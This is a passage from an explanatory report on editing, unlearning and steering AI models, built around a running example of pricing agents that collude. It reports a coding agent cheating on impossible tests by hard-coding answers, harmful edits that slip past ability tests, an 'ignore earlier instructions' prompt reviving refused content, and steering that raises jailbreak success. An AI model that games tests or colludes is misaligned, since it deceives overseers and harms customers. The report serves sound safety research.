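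Two practices in the earlier tests account for most of the gap. Testers used teacher forcing, supplying the correct words so far at every step, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest of the answer. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever came next. One edited model, asked for the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, named Röntgen and then kept repeating the name. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as requested, and then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. In one comparison, letting a ROME-edited model finish its answer lowered the success rate from 78% to 56%. Such failures matter less for shop A's agent, which outputs a single price, than for shop B's, which may write several paragraphs before it names one.

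Corrections also tend to arrive one after another. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate in Yang and colleagues' realistic test was about 9%. ROME's was 0.1%, and a form of fine-tuning did best, at about 40%.

Ren and colleagues ran a similar test with more recent methods. The scores for ROME and MEND again fell to nearly zero over a long series of edits. AlphaEdit, which confines changes to directions that old knowledge barely uses, did much better on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 69% on the edited questions and 56% on rephrasings. Its locality score was only 8%, but even an unedited model can score low on this measure. In a related test on another model, the locality score was 15.5 before any edits and 8 after editing with AlphaEdit.

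A method that stores new facts as text, without changing the weights, beat all the weight edits. It adds the relevant facts to the prompt with each question, which slows the model's answers. On a model trained to reason step by step, it got 90% of the questions about edited facts right after a long series of edits, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit.

### Consequences that don't follow

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and no longer say that a tourist can visit it in Seattle. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for these implied changes and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. Edited models do worst on questions that take two steps of reasoning, according to *RIPPLECOT*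 (2024), and results get worse as the number of steps grows.

Edited models still do worse on the facts an edit implies than on the edit itself. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) used logical rules from a database of linked facts to work out what each edit implied. ROME and fine-tuning scored up to 24% lower on the implied facts than on the edited ones. In Ren and colleagues' test, AlphaEdit scored under 9% on questions about implied facts after many edits.

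One possible reason is that an edit ties a name to a word without changing anything the model could reason with. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested this by editing models with a statement and then testing them with its negation. If an edited model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris", it should not also complete "The Space Needle is not in" with "Paris". After correcting for answers that ignored the negation, success rates were very low for every method. A pricing agent that made the same mistake would react the same way whether or not shop B had cut its price.

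Edits can also fail in models that reason before they answer. Ren and colleagues found cases in which an edit made the model begin with the right word, but the model then reasoned its way back to the old fact, sometimes inventing an explanation to connect the two. Shop B's agent could similarly begin by accepting a lower price and then reason its way back to 30 euros.

### Thousands of edits

Why do many small changes add up to so much damage? Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let $s_k$ be the typical size of the activations along direction $k$ before an edit, and $c_k$ the amount by which the edit shifts them. The relative change is

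$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k},$$

so a shift that is negligible in a strong direction can swamp a weak one. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction varied about 100 million times as much as the weakest. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number. For ROME and MEMIT, larger relative changes did go with lower success as edits accumulated, but for AlphaEdit there was no clear relationship. Ren and colleagues themselves call the theory a hypothesis.

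Several groups have since built editors that last much longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the observation that MEMIT copes with 10,000 edits made together but fails after about 2,000 made one at a time. Their remedy is to make each new edit in such a way that the weights always equal the solution for all the edits so far. Using the notation from the derivation of MEMIT, with $A_0 = C_0$, the update for the next pair $(k, v)$ is

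$$A_{j+1} = A_j + kk^{\top}, \qquad W_{j+1} = W_j + (v - W_jk)\,k^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A$ is a running record of every key that the layer has to respect, including those from earlier edits.

In the two-input example, MEMIT's edit raised the second number in the output for the key $(1, 1)$ from 1 to 1.56, short of the editor's target of 2. It also changed the output for $(0, 1)$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(0,\, 1.44)$. If the editor then makes a second edit to restore that output without a record of the first key, the number for $(1, 1)$ falls to 1.33, which undoes much of the first edit. With the record, it falls only to 1.43, but the repair is slightly worse because the number for $(0, 1)$ comes down to 1.29 instead of 1.22.

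Liu and colleagues prove that under this rule the weights can't grow beyond a fixed bound, whereas for methods without a record the bound rises in proportion to the number of edits. The proof assumes that all keys and target values come from the original model. It also doesn't fully cover methods that edit several layers in turn, although the rule worked well with them in practice.

After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, 91% of the new facts were still in place. The model scored 70.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.5 after the first thousand edits. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), a model kept most of its language skills through 20,877 edits. With older editors, those skills had collapsed by about 4,000 edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) found that its method preserved mathematics and coding ability better than MEMIT, ROME or fine-tuning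 across 10,000 edits. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), three recent methods largely preserved the model's general abilities.

These results show that repeated editing need not wreck a model, but they do much less to address the other criticisms. Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful if the target answer is the most probable one, which is an easier test than having the model write a whole answer and stop in the right place. Even so, the edited model gave the new answer to only 49% of rephrased questions on the same set of facts, and its locality score was 8.8. Both scores were nearly as low after the first thousand edits, at 54% and 11.3, so the length of the series doesn't explain them. The method did better on a second set of questions, with 85% for rephrasings and a locality score of 37.

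Changing a pricing agent might take only a few edits, so how well each edit generalizes would matter more than how well the method holds up over thousands of edits. An edit that works for only half the ways of wording a question might also work for only half the kinds of price cut.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit. This method restores activations one at a time to see which bring back the right answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is best edited where the network stores it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well a ROME edit at that layer worked.

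The tracing result for a layer was almost unrelated to the success of edits there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that success varied little, since the average edit achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, it was still better to ignore the tracing result and pick an early or middle layer.

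Current practice fits this finding. Liu and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8 of Qwen3-8B for every fact, regardless of where tracing might locate it. For shop A's agent, tracing could still show which layers process a price cut by shop B, but someone editing the model would have to test edits at several layers to learn which one works.

The result also means that editing one part of the network can override a fact from another part, so whatever produced the old answer may still be there.

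### Suppression and removal

Suppressing a behaviour stops a model from showing it but leaves what is needed to produce it in the weights, while removing the behaviour gets rid of that too. Researchers may not be able to tell the difference from the model's answers, so they briefly train the model on the material it is supposed to have forgotten and measure how fast the old ability comes back. If it returns much faster than a model that never had it would learn it, the weights had probably kept most of it.

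Lee and colleagues showed that a model can appear to have lost a skill but still relearn it quickly. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and an identical model, the "oracle", on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero and the bilingual model's outputs gave no sign that it had ever learnt Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster than the oracle. They found the same result in arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

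The researchers also used distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs, to make a third network with random initial weights copy the oracle. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, so distillation had passed on the visible behaviour without the hidden skill. Distillation also worked when the network being copied had gone through ordinary unlearning, so a developer doesn't need an oracle.

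Distilling into a fresh network costs nearly as much as training one. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. If $\theta$ stands for its weights and $N$ for random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to erase and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. The damaged network then learns to copy the unlearned model. A higher $\alpha$ makes the skill harder to bring back but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data for 60–80% of the computation. On a more realistic test, which used questions about dangerous biology and hacking, the advantage shrank. General knowledge dropped by almost 5%, and some rival methods offered a similar compromise. Lee and colleagues suspect that they had distilled on too little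 data.

Methods published in 2026 slow relearning but do not prevent it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes models relearn more slowly than older methods do, but they still relearn faster than a model retrained without the material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that, among models that had forgotten equally well, those trained with its addition recovered less afterwards. The method in *BLADE* (2026) left almost no trace of the forgotten material in a model's answers, but the method still performed worse after a single pass of training on that material.

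*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring forgotten content back, even when nobody intends it to. Resisting clever prompts is different from resisting retraining. *DUET* (2026) started with a model that refused to discuss Harry Potter because of an instruction, and distilled that refusal into the model's weights. Before the distillation, a prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the score on the forbidden questions from 4.5 to 37.6. Afterward, it raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. That comparison involved no further training, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge was gone.

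### Training after the edit

Fine-tuning can also erase corrections to facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models, fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks and counted how many edits survived, across 254 combinations of model, method and data. Some combinations lost most of their edits, while others lost almost none. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 2 after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit cut the success rate from 93% to 24%, but the same kind of fine-tuning on GPT-J only lowered the success rate of MEMIT's edits from 99.1% to 98.7%. Developers can't assume that edits will last, or that fine-tuning will remove a malicious one.

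Knowledge from a model's original training seems to last better than edited knowledge. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. Later fine-tuning hardly affected the original facts, but the model lost many of the edited ones.

The two studies seem to disagree about how to protect an edit. Wen and Zhang kept most edits intact by fine-tuning only layers far from the edited one. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers destroyed more edits than training all of them. The results may differ because of how much of the network was trained, since Wen and Zhang got the best protection by training only the last eight of 48 layers. An edit is triggered by a particular input, called a key, which the earlier layers produce. If those layers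 change, the edited matrix may no longer receive that key, even if the matrix itself is unchanged.

In all these experiments, the later training had nothing to do with the edit. An agent that goes on learning from rewards is in a worse position, because its training may favour precisely the behaviour that the edit was meant to stop. Suppose shop A's agent can respond to a price cut in the old way, with probability $p$, or in the new way. Let $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ be the average profits that follow, and let a single number $\theta$ in the network control the choice through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The expected profit is $J = pR_{\text{old}} + (1-p)R_{\text{new}}$, and its gradient is

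$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}}).$$

An edit can make the old response's probability $p$ very small, but it does not change the sign of the gradient. If the old response still gets more reward, every training step makes it a little more likely. At $p = 0.01$ the gradient is only about a twenty-fifth of what it is at $p = 0.5$, so the old behaviour would come back slowly at first and then faster, and an auditor who tested the agent a week after the edit might see nothing wrong.

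The marketplace could have the agent's weights frozen after the edit, but then the agent couldn't adapt when costs or demand changed. It could instead order a new edit each time the old prices returned, which would require an editor that keeps working through a long series of edits. Shop B's language model avoids the problem while its weights stay fixed, but its developer may fine-tune it again at any time.

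More thorough removal would only delay the old behaviour's return. A network distilled from scratch relearns a skill about as slowly as one that never had it, but shop A's agent never had a pricing strategy and still reached 30 euros within months. To keep the old behaviour from returning while the agent keeps learning, the training has to stop rewarding it.

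## Can an edit change how an agent acts?

To edit conduct, Huang and colleagues write it in the same form as a fact, where $s$ is a moral scenario, $r$ stands for "what the agent does in it" and $o$ is the action. An edit keeps the scenario and replaces the action:

$$(s, r, o) \;\to\; (s, r, o^*).$$

In one scenario, a student discussing a finished group project with their group can either share the credit or exaggerate their own part. Huang and colleagues shorten this to "discussing group project contributions" and ask the model how it would behave in that situation. They also edit moral judgements, where $s$ is an action and $o$ is the model's judgement of it.

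Their test collection, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday social norms to dilemmas such as whether a doctor should end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The model chooses an action in only 201 of them. In the other 800 it judges somebody's behaviour, which is weaker evidence of how it would act, since a model could condemn exaggeration and still exaggerate.

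Huang and colleagues mainly compared ROME, masked fine-tuning (which computes the loss only on the words of the new answer) and an instruction in the prompt. The two methods that change weights were highly effective at producing the chosen behaviour, while the instruction was less consistent. The paper shows these success rates only in bar charts, without the figures.

Harmful edits also worked, and could make a model take the credit as easily as share it. Huang and colleagues could only try instructions on commercial models, because outsiders can't change those models' weights. The models followed instructions to behave well much more often than instructions to behave badly. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 resisted harmful instructions better than earlier models did, but this resistance does little to stop someone who has the weights and can edit them.

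### One edit, many choices

Huang and colleagues also tested the models on other scenarios after a single edit. The edit often changed the models' choices there too, and a harmful edit could make a model's moral choices worse across several datasets. Editing affected answers to questions about justice and virtue the most, and answers to questions about duties the least.

Changing other choices is a failure of locality, even when those choices improve. If the edit targets the group project, the doctor's decision should have stayed the same. An editor who welcomes that change still didn't choose it and may not have checked what else changed.

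It seems fair for an editor who wants a more honest agent to count the wider effect as generality if they defined the wider target beforehand and tested the edit against it. But one edited scenario doesn't determine how far the change should spread. An edit that makes shop B's agent reject a rival's offer to fix prices might also make it reject a supplier's bulk discount, because the network could represent both responses as "refusing deals".

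Standard tests of ability would probably miss such a change. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 62.2% of yes-or-no knowledge questions before editing, 61.8% after harmful ROME edits and 61.0% after benevolent ones. Its scores on mathematics and simple inference also barely changed. Huang and colleagues point out that such stable scores would help someone tamper with an agent unnoticed. An auditor would have to test the agent's conduct directly, in situations the editor did not choose.

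The edited models were small, with seven or eight billion weights in the versions the paper lists. Each test was a single reply to a described situation, whereas an agent in a marketplace acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it sees next. Even if a model's test reply is that it would compete fairly, it might behave differently after three weeks of losses.

### How a steering vector works

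Steering vectors leave the weights alone and change the activations at one layer while the model runs. To make one, the editor collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that show its opposite, records the model's activations on both, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. If $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $D_+$ the examples with the behaviour and $D_-$ those without it,

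$$v = \mathbb{E}_{D_+}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{D_-}[h], \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is positive to encourage the behaviour and negative to suppress it. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) wrote five prompts that elicit each trait and five that elicit the opposite or neutral behaviour. They paired each prompt with 20 questions and took the activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

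Suppose the layer has only two numbers and the editor wants less flattery. Two flattering answers give activations of $(4, 0)$ and $(6, 2)$, with an average of $(5, 1)$. Two frank ones give $(1, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, with an average of $(2, 5)$. The steering vector is then

$$v = (5, 1) - (2, 5) = (3, -4).$$

A new question produces the activation $(6, 2)$, which is close to the flattering examples. With $\alpha = -0.5$ it becomes $(6, 2) - (1.5, -2) = (4.5,\, 4)$, about midway between the two groups. With $\alpha = -2$ it becomes $(0, 10)$, which is far from any activation the editor recorded. The later layers may never have received an input like this in training, so their output could be nonsense.

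The example also shows how side effects arise. The vector changes both numbers, so if later layers use the second one to determine whether the model refuses a dangerous request, reducing flattery will also change refusals. Averaging removes differences between individual examples but keeps any systematic difference between the two groups.

Choosing the layer and the strength takes trial and error. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found that as they increased $\alpha$, the trait became stronger and then weaker, while the answers became steadily less coherent. The distance between the two averages did not predict how well a vector would work. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but much lower on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the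 model already has but cannot easily supply knowledge. Over all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones.

More elaborate methods have not changed this result. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two models, with up to 500 concepts per method. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. The models were again small, at two and nine billion weights, and the task was to bring a concept into an answer, which is quite different from stopping an agent from doing something profitable.

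### Steering over a long task

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that problem. The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. Their agent, the 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, wrote and ran code to solve programming problems. They used problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. They built their vectors from recorded sessions of up to 120 turns.

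Without intervention, the agent cheated on 27% of the impossible problems. The best steering vector reduced this to 0%, and the agent solved 82% of ordinary problems, up from 75%. The researchers found this vector by optimising it to make honest continuations more likely and cheating ones less likely.

They also tried a gentler operation called capping. Let $u$ be a steering vector scaled to length one, and let $p = u \cdot h$ measure how far an activation points in its direction. Capping changes the activation only if $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

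$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\,u.$$

In the flattery example, $u = (0.6, -0.8)$. The activation $(6, 2)$ has $p = 2$, so a cap at $\tau = 0$ moves it to $(4.8,\, 3.6)$. The frank activation $(2, 5)$ has $p = -2.8$, so the cap doesn't change it. Adding $-0.5v$ to every activation would have moved it to $(0.5,\, 7)$. In Meek and colleagues' tests, capping lowered cheating to 3% or less with no significant loss of ability.

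Adding a list of rules against cheating to the prompt did about as well, at 2%. Meek and colleagues expect such rules to become less effective in very long sessions, when software shortens the agent's context or other agents send conflicting instructions. They also report that hostile prompts may undo most of the benefit. It seems plausible that the rules would weaken for shop B's agent, which reads a growing file of notes. Still, the marketplace would have good reason to try an instruction first, because it costs almost nothing.

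The direction for cheating affected the model's short stories as well as its code. Steering towards cheating made the protagonists lie more often, and steering away from it made them somewhat more honest. As with the moral edits, a change meant for one kind of choice affected others, this time in a model more than three times as large.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure extracts a vector automatically and needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A developer can then track how strongly the trait shows up in the model's activations, or subtract the vector from them while the model runs.

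Another use, preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that training shifts the weights less toward that trait. Suppose the training data contain flattering answers, and the model can match them only if its activations move two units in the flattering direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce that shift. If software already adds the two units, the model can fit the data without that change. The developer removes the vector after training, which ideally removes the flattery too.

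Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved scores on the knowledge test MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else it changed in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models kept their knowledge scores and coherence, but the method was less successful at suppressing unwanted traits. After fine-tuning on data full of invented facts, all three models still invented facts at least 70% of the time, even with the strongest steering.

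Refusals changed much more than the trait did. In one seven-billion-weight model, steering against making things up cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 72.3% to 4.4%. The fine-tuning data seem to have weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage rather than added safety. When a Llama model was steered against flattery, the success rate of attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while another safety test showed a slight improvement. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. The large ones are less likely to be, and neither the knowledge test nor the measure of the trait would have revealed them.

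### Adding and subtracting weights

The same subtraction works on weights. Take a model with weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tune a copy until it behaves in some desired way, which gives the weights $\theta_b$. The difference, called a task vector, represents what fine-tuning changed, and an editor can apply it at any strength:

$$\tau_b = \theta_b - \theta_0, \qquad \theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\tau_b.$$

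*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) builds the direction from two copies of a model trained on opposing behaviours. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) calls this variant contrastive weight steering. If one copy learns to flatter and the other to be frank, the direction is $\theta_{\text{flatter}} - \theta_{\text{frank}}$. Changes that both copies share, such as a preference for the answer length in the training data, largely cancel out. Any other difference between the two datasets still affects the direction, so the risk of side effects is about the same as when steering with activations.

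An edited model has the practical advantage of needing no extra software while it runs. Shop B couldn't simply switch the edit off, as it could with a steering vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, and reports that training both together outperformed either alone.

Building a change into a model's weights does not guarantee that the new behaviour will last. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers built steering into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them. The changes to the weights persisted, but in some runs the old behaviour came back. An authority that checked only whether its edit was still present in a pricing agent's weights could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent still behaved as ordered. *VSPO* (2026) instead tries to make a change last by steering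 a model during reinforcement learning, so that the model can learn from the steered behaviour.

### Policies learnt from reward

Shop A's agent is a smaller network that learnt from profit alone and has no prompt to change. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to steer such a network. The network in the paper had learnt to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the corner instead of to the cheese.

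About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 groups of activations that tracked the position of the cheese, each forming a grid that matched the maze. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often made the agent go to the matching place in the maze and ignore the real cheese. The researchers also made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese.

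The edits gave only partial control over the agent. They could not send it everywhere, and editing all 11 groups worked only a little better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more. Similarly, someone who edits one representation of "shop B has undercut us" in shop A's network might leave others unchanged.

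Poupart and colleagues found a more basic problem with contrasting examples. They trained agents to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to make them prefer the upper one. With the usual steering vector, the probability of that route was 0.41, compared with 0.43 without steering. At the square where the routes divide, the agent observes the same thing whichever way it then goes, so its activations are also the same and their difference is zero. Examples from later squares do differ, but they reflect where the agent ended up and have little to do with how it chose.

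The same would happen with shop A. If the agent sees a price cut by shop B and sometimes retaliates and sometimes doesn't, its activations just before the two choices are identical. If a language model reasons in words before it acts, its activations differ before the two choices because it has written different text by then. This may be part of why Meek and colleagues' contrasts worked.

Poupart and colleagues' remedy is to ask which change in the activations would make the better action more likely. They score each action by the total reward $G$ that follows, subtract a baseline $b$ and average the gradients:

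$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)\big],$$

where $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ after observation $o$. (The full formula also corrects for examples that come from a different policy.) To see why this works, suppose the agent matches shop B's cut calmly with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot h})$ and otherwise starts a price war. The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)w$, and the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-pw$. Take one example of each response, score the calm one $+1$ and the price war $-1$, and set the baseline to zero. Then

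$$v = \tfrac12\big[(1-p)w + pw\big] = \tfrac12 w,$$

although the activation $h$ was the same in both examples. Adding $v$ raises $w \cdot h$ and makes the calm response more likely. In the two-route test, this method raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, close to the 0.86 that fine-tuning achieved.

The results were less reliable with several agents. In simulated football, steering one team towards passing increased its completed passes from 6 to about 30 a match. But when Poupart and colleagues fitted a vector for the same purpose to a team that already passed often, its completed passes fell from 70 to 28. Steering towards winning the ball back had little effect on any team. Winning the ball depends on several players acting together, so it is hard to work out which player's actions led to it.

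The strongest recent result uses an edit that changes as the agent acts. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of drones that had learnt to fly to their goals without collisions. To make them also keep a square formation on the way, the researchers froze the original network and trained a second, small network to adjust a few of the frozen network's internal features at every step, according to where the other drones were. The formation error fell from 0.280 to 0.086, and 98.5% of flights had no collision. A fixed steering vector raised the error to 0.466, and no drone reached its goal safely. Fine-tuning the original network reduced the error only to 0.199 and caused more collisions. The method also ran on real drones.

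To train the second network, Das and colleagues needed a reward that measured how well the drones kept formation. Poupart and colleagues also needed a score for each action. Both methods require the editor to specify numerically what the agent should do. For shop A, the marketplace would need a measure of how collusive a sequence of prices is, and it could also use such a measure in the agent's training.

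## How does constrained policy optimisation work?

Suppose the marketplace does have a numerical measure of how collusive shop A's prices are. It could subtract that number from the shop's profit and train the agent on the difference. Constrained learning instead leaves profit unchanged and treats the measure as a separate quantity, called a cost, whose total must stay within a limit. Researchers model such problems as constrained Markov decision processes.

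An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For shop A's agent, the state could be yesterday's prices and sales, the action today's price, and the reward today's profit. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state, and its expected total reward is

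$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The constrained version adds a cost $C(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. The expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as $J(\pi)$, with $C$ in place of $R$, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

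A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) set $\gamma$ to 0.995, so a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 200$. If shop A's daily cost were the excess of its price over the competitive price, in euros, a limit of 200 would allow an average excess of one euro.

### A limit and a penalty

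With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses a number $\lambda$, which sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth, and trains the agent to maximise $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$. The developer finds out how much cost the agent incurs only after training. With a limit, the developer instead chooses how much cost is acceptable.

The right penalty is hard to guess. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle and was penalised whenever it left a safe strip. With a penalty of 1 it spent far too much time outside the strip, and with a penalty of 5 it stayed inside but never learnt to earn any reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest penalty that left the agent with more than 75% of its unpenalised reward was 1 in one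 environment and 30 in two others.

A penalty can also go out of date. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that if every reward becomes ten times as large, the best policy under a limit stays the same, but the penalty that produces it must also be ten times as large. If shop A's profits doubled because more people wanted kettles, last year's penalty would deter its agent only half as much.

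Sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right policy, even if the developer knows the rewards and costs exactly. Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Action A brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, action B brings a reward of 6 and no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 1. If the agent takes A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $4p$, so $p$ can be at most $1/4$. The best policy takes A with probability $1/4$ and earns an expected reward of 7, whereas an agent that never randomised would have to take B and would earn 6.

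Now replace the limit with a penalty on whatever cost exceeds 1. The agent maximises

$$6 + 4p - \lambda(4p - 1) = 6 + \lambda + 4(1 - \lambda)\,p.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, this grows with $p$, so the agent always takes A and incurs a cost of 4. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it shrinks as $p$ grows, so the agent never takes A. At $\lambda = 1$, $p$ drops out and every policy scores 7, including the one that always takes A. The right mixture is among the best policies at that penalty, but solving the penalised problem doesn't distinguish it from the others.

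$\lambda = 1$ is still the correct value in one respect. The highest penalised score is $10 - 3\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and $6 + \lambda$ when it is above 1, so it is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 7, the most reward the agent can earn within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this lowest score equals the highest reward within the limit for constrained reinforcement learning in general, though only approximately when the policy is a neural network of limited size. A developer who finds the best penalty therefore learns how much reward is attainable within the limit, but does not necessarily get a policy that attains it.

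The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why a fixed penalty can't always replace a constraint. An ordinary decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, and it is still an ordinary decision process after a fixed penalty is added to the reward. In a constrained process, the best policy may have to randomise. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy wins equally often, so the opponent's strategy gives a player no reason to randomise. The player randomises because an opponent could exploit any other strategy.

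The problem also arises when an agent makes a sequence of choices. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region. For most values of the two penalties, the agent neglects at least one of the two required regions. When both penalties equal 1, all policies score the same.

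In practice, randomising is also hard to explain or account for. The blog post gives the example of a website that rolls dice to decide what each customer sees. If action A were a high price and action B the competitive one, shop A's agent would stay within its limit by charging the high price one day in four.

### Raising and lowering the multiplier

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. The adjustable penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below:

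$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in round $k$ and $\eta$ is a step size. The agent then trains on the reward minus $\lambda_{k+1}$ times the cost, and the cycle repeats.

Take the two actions again, with $\eta = 0.3$, and let the agent switch at once to whichever action is best for the current multiplier:

| Round | Multiplier | Action | Reward | Cost | Next multiplier |
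|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 10 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | A | 10 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | B | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | B | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | B | 6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | A | 10 | 4 | 1.8 |

From round 2 on, the agent takes A in every fourth round, so its average reward is 7 and its average cost is 1. But a developer who stopped training after any one round and deployed the latest policy would get one that either breaks the cost limit or earns less reward than it could.

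Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this holds more widely. If some policy stays strictly inside the limits, the long-run averages meet those limits and the average reward is close to the best possible, but the policies may never converge. Averaging all the past policies would give the right mixture, but with neural networks this would generally mean storing every one.

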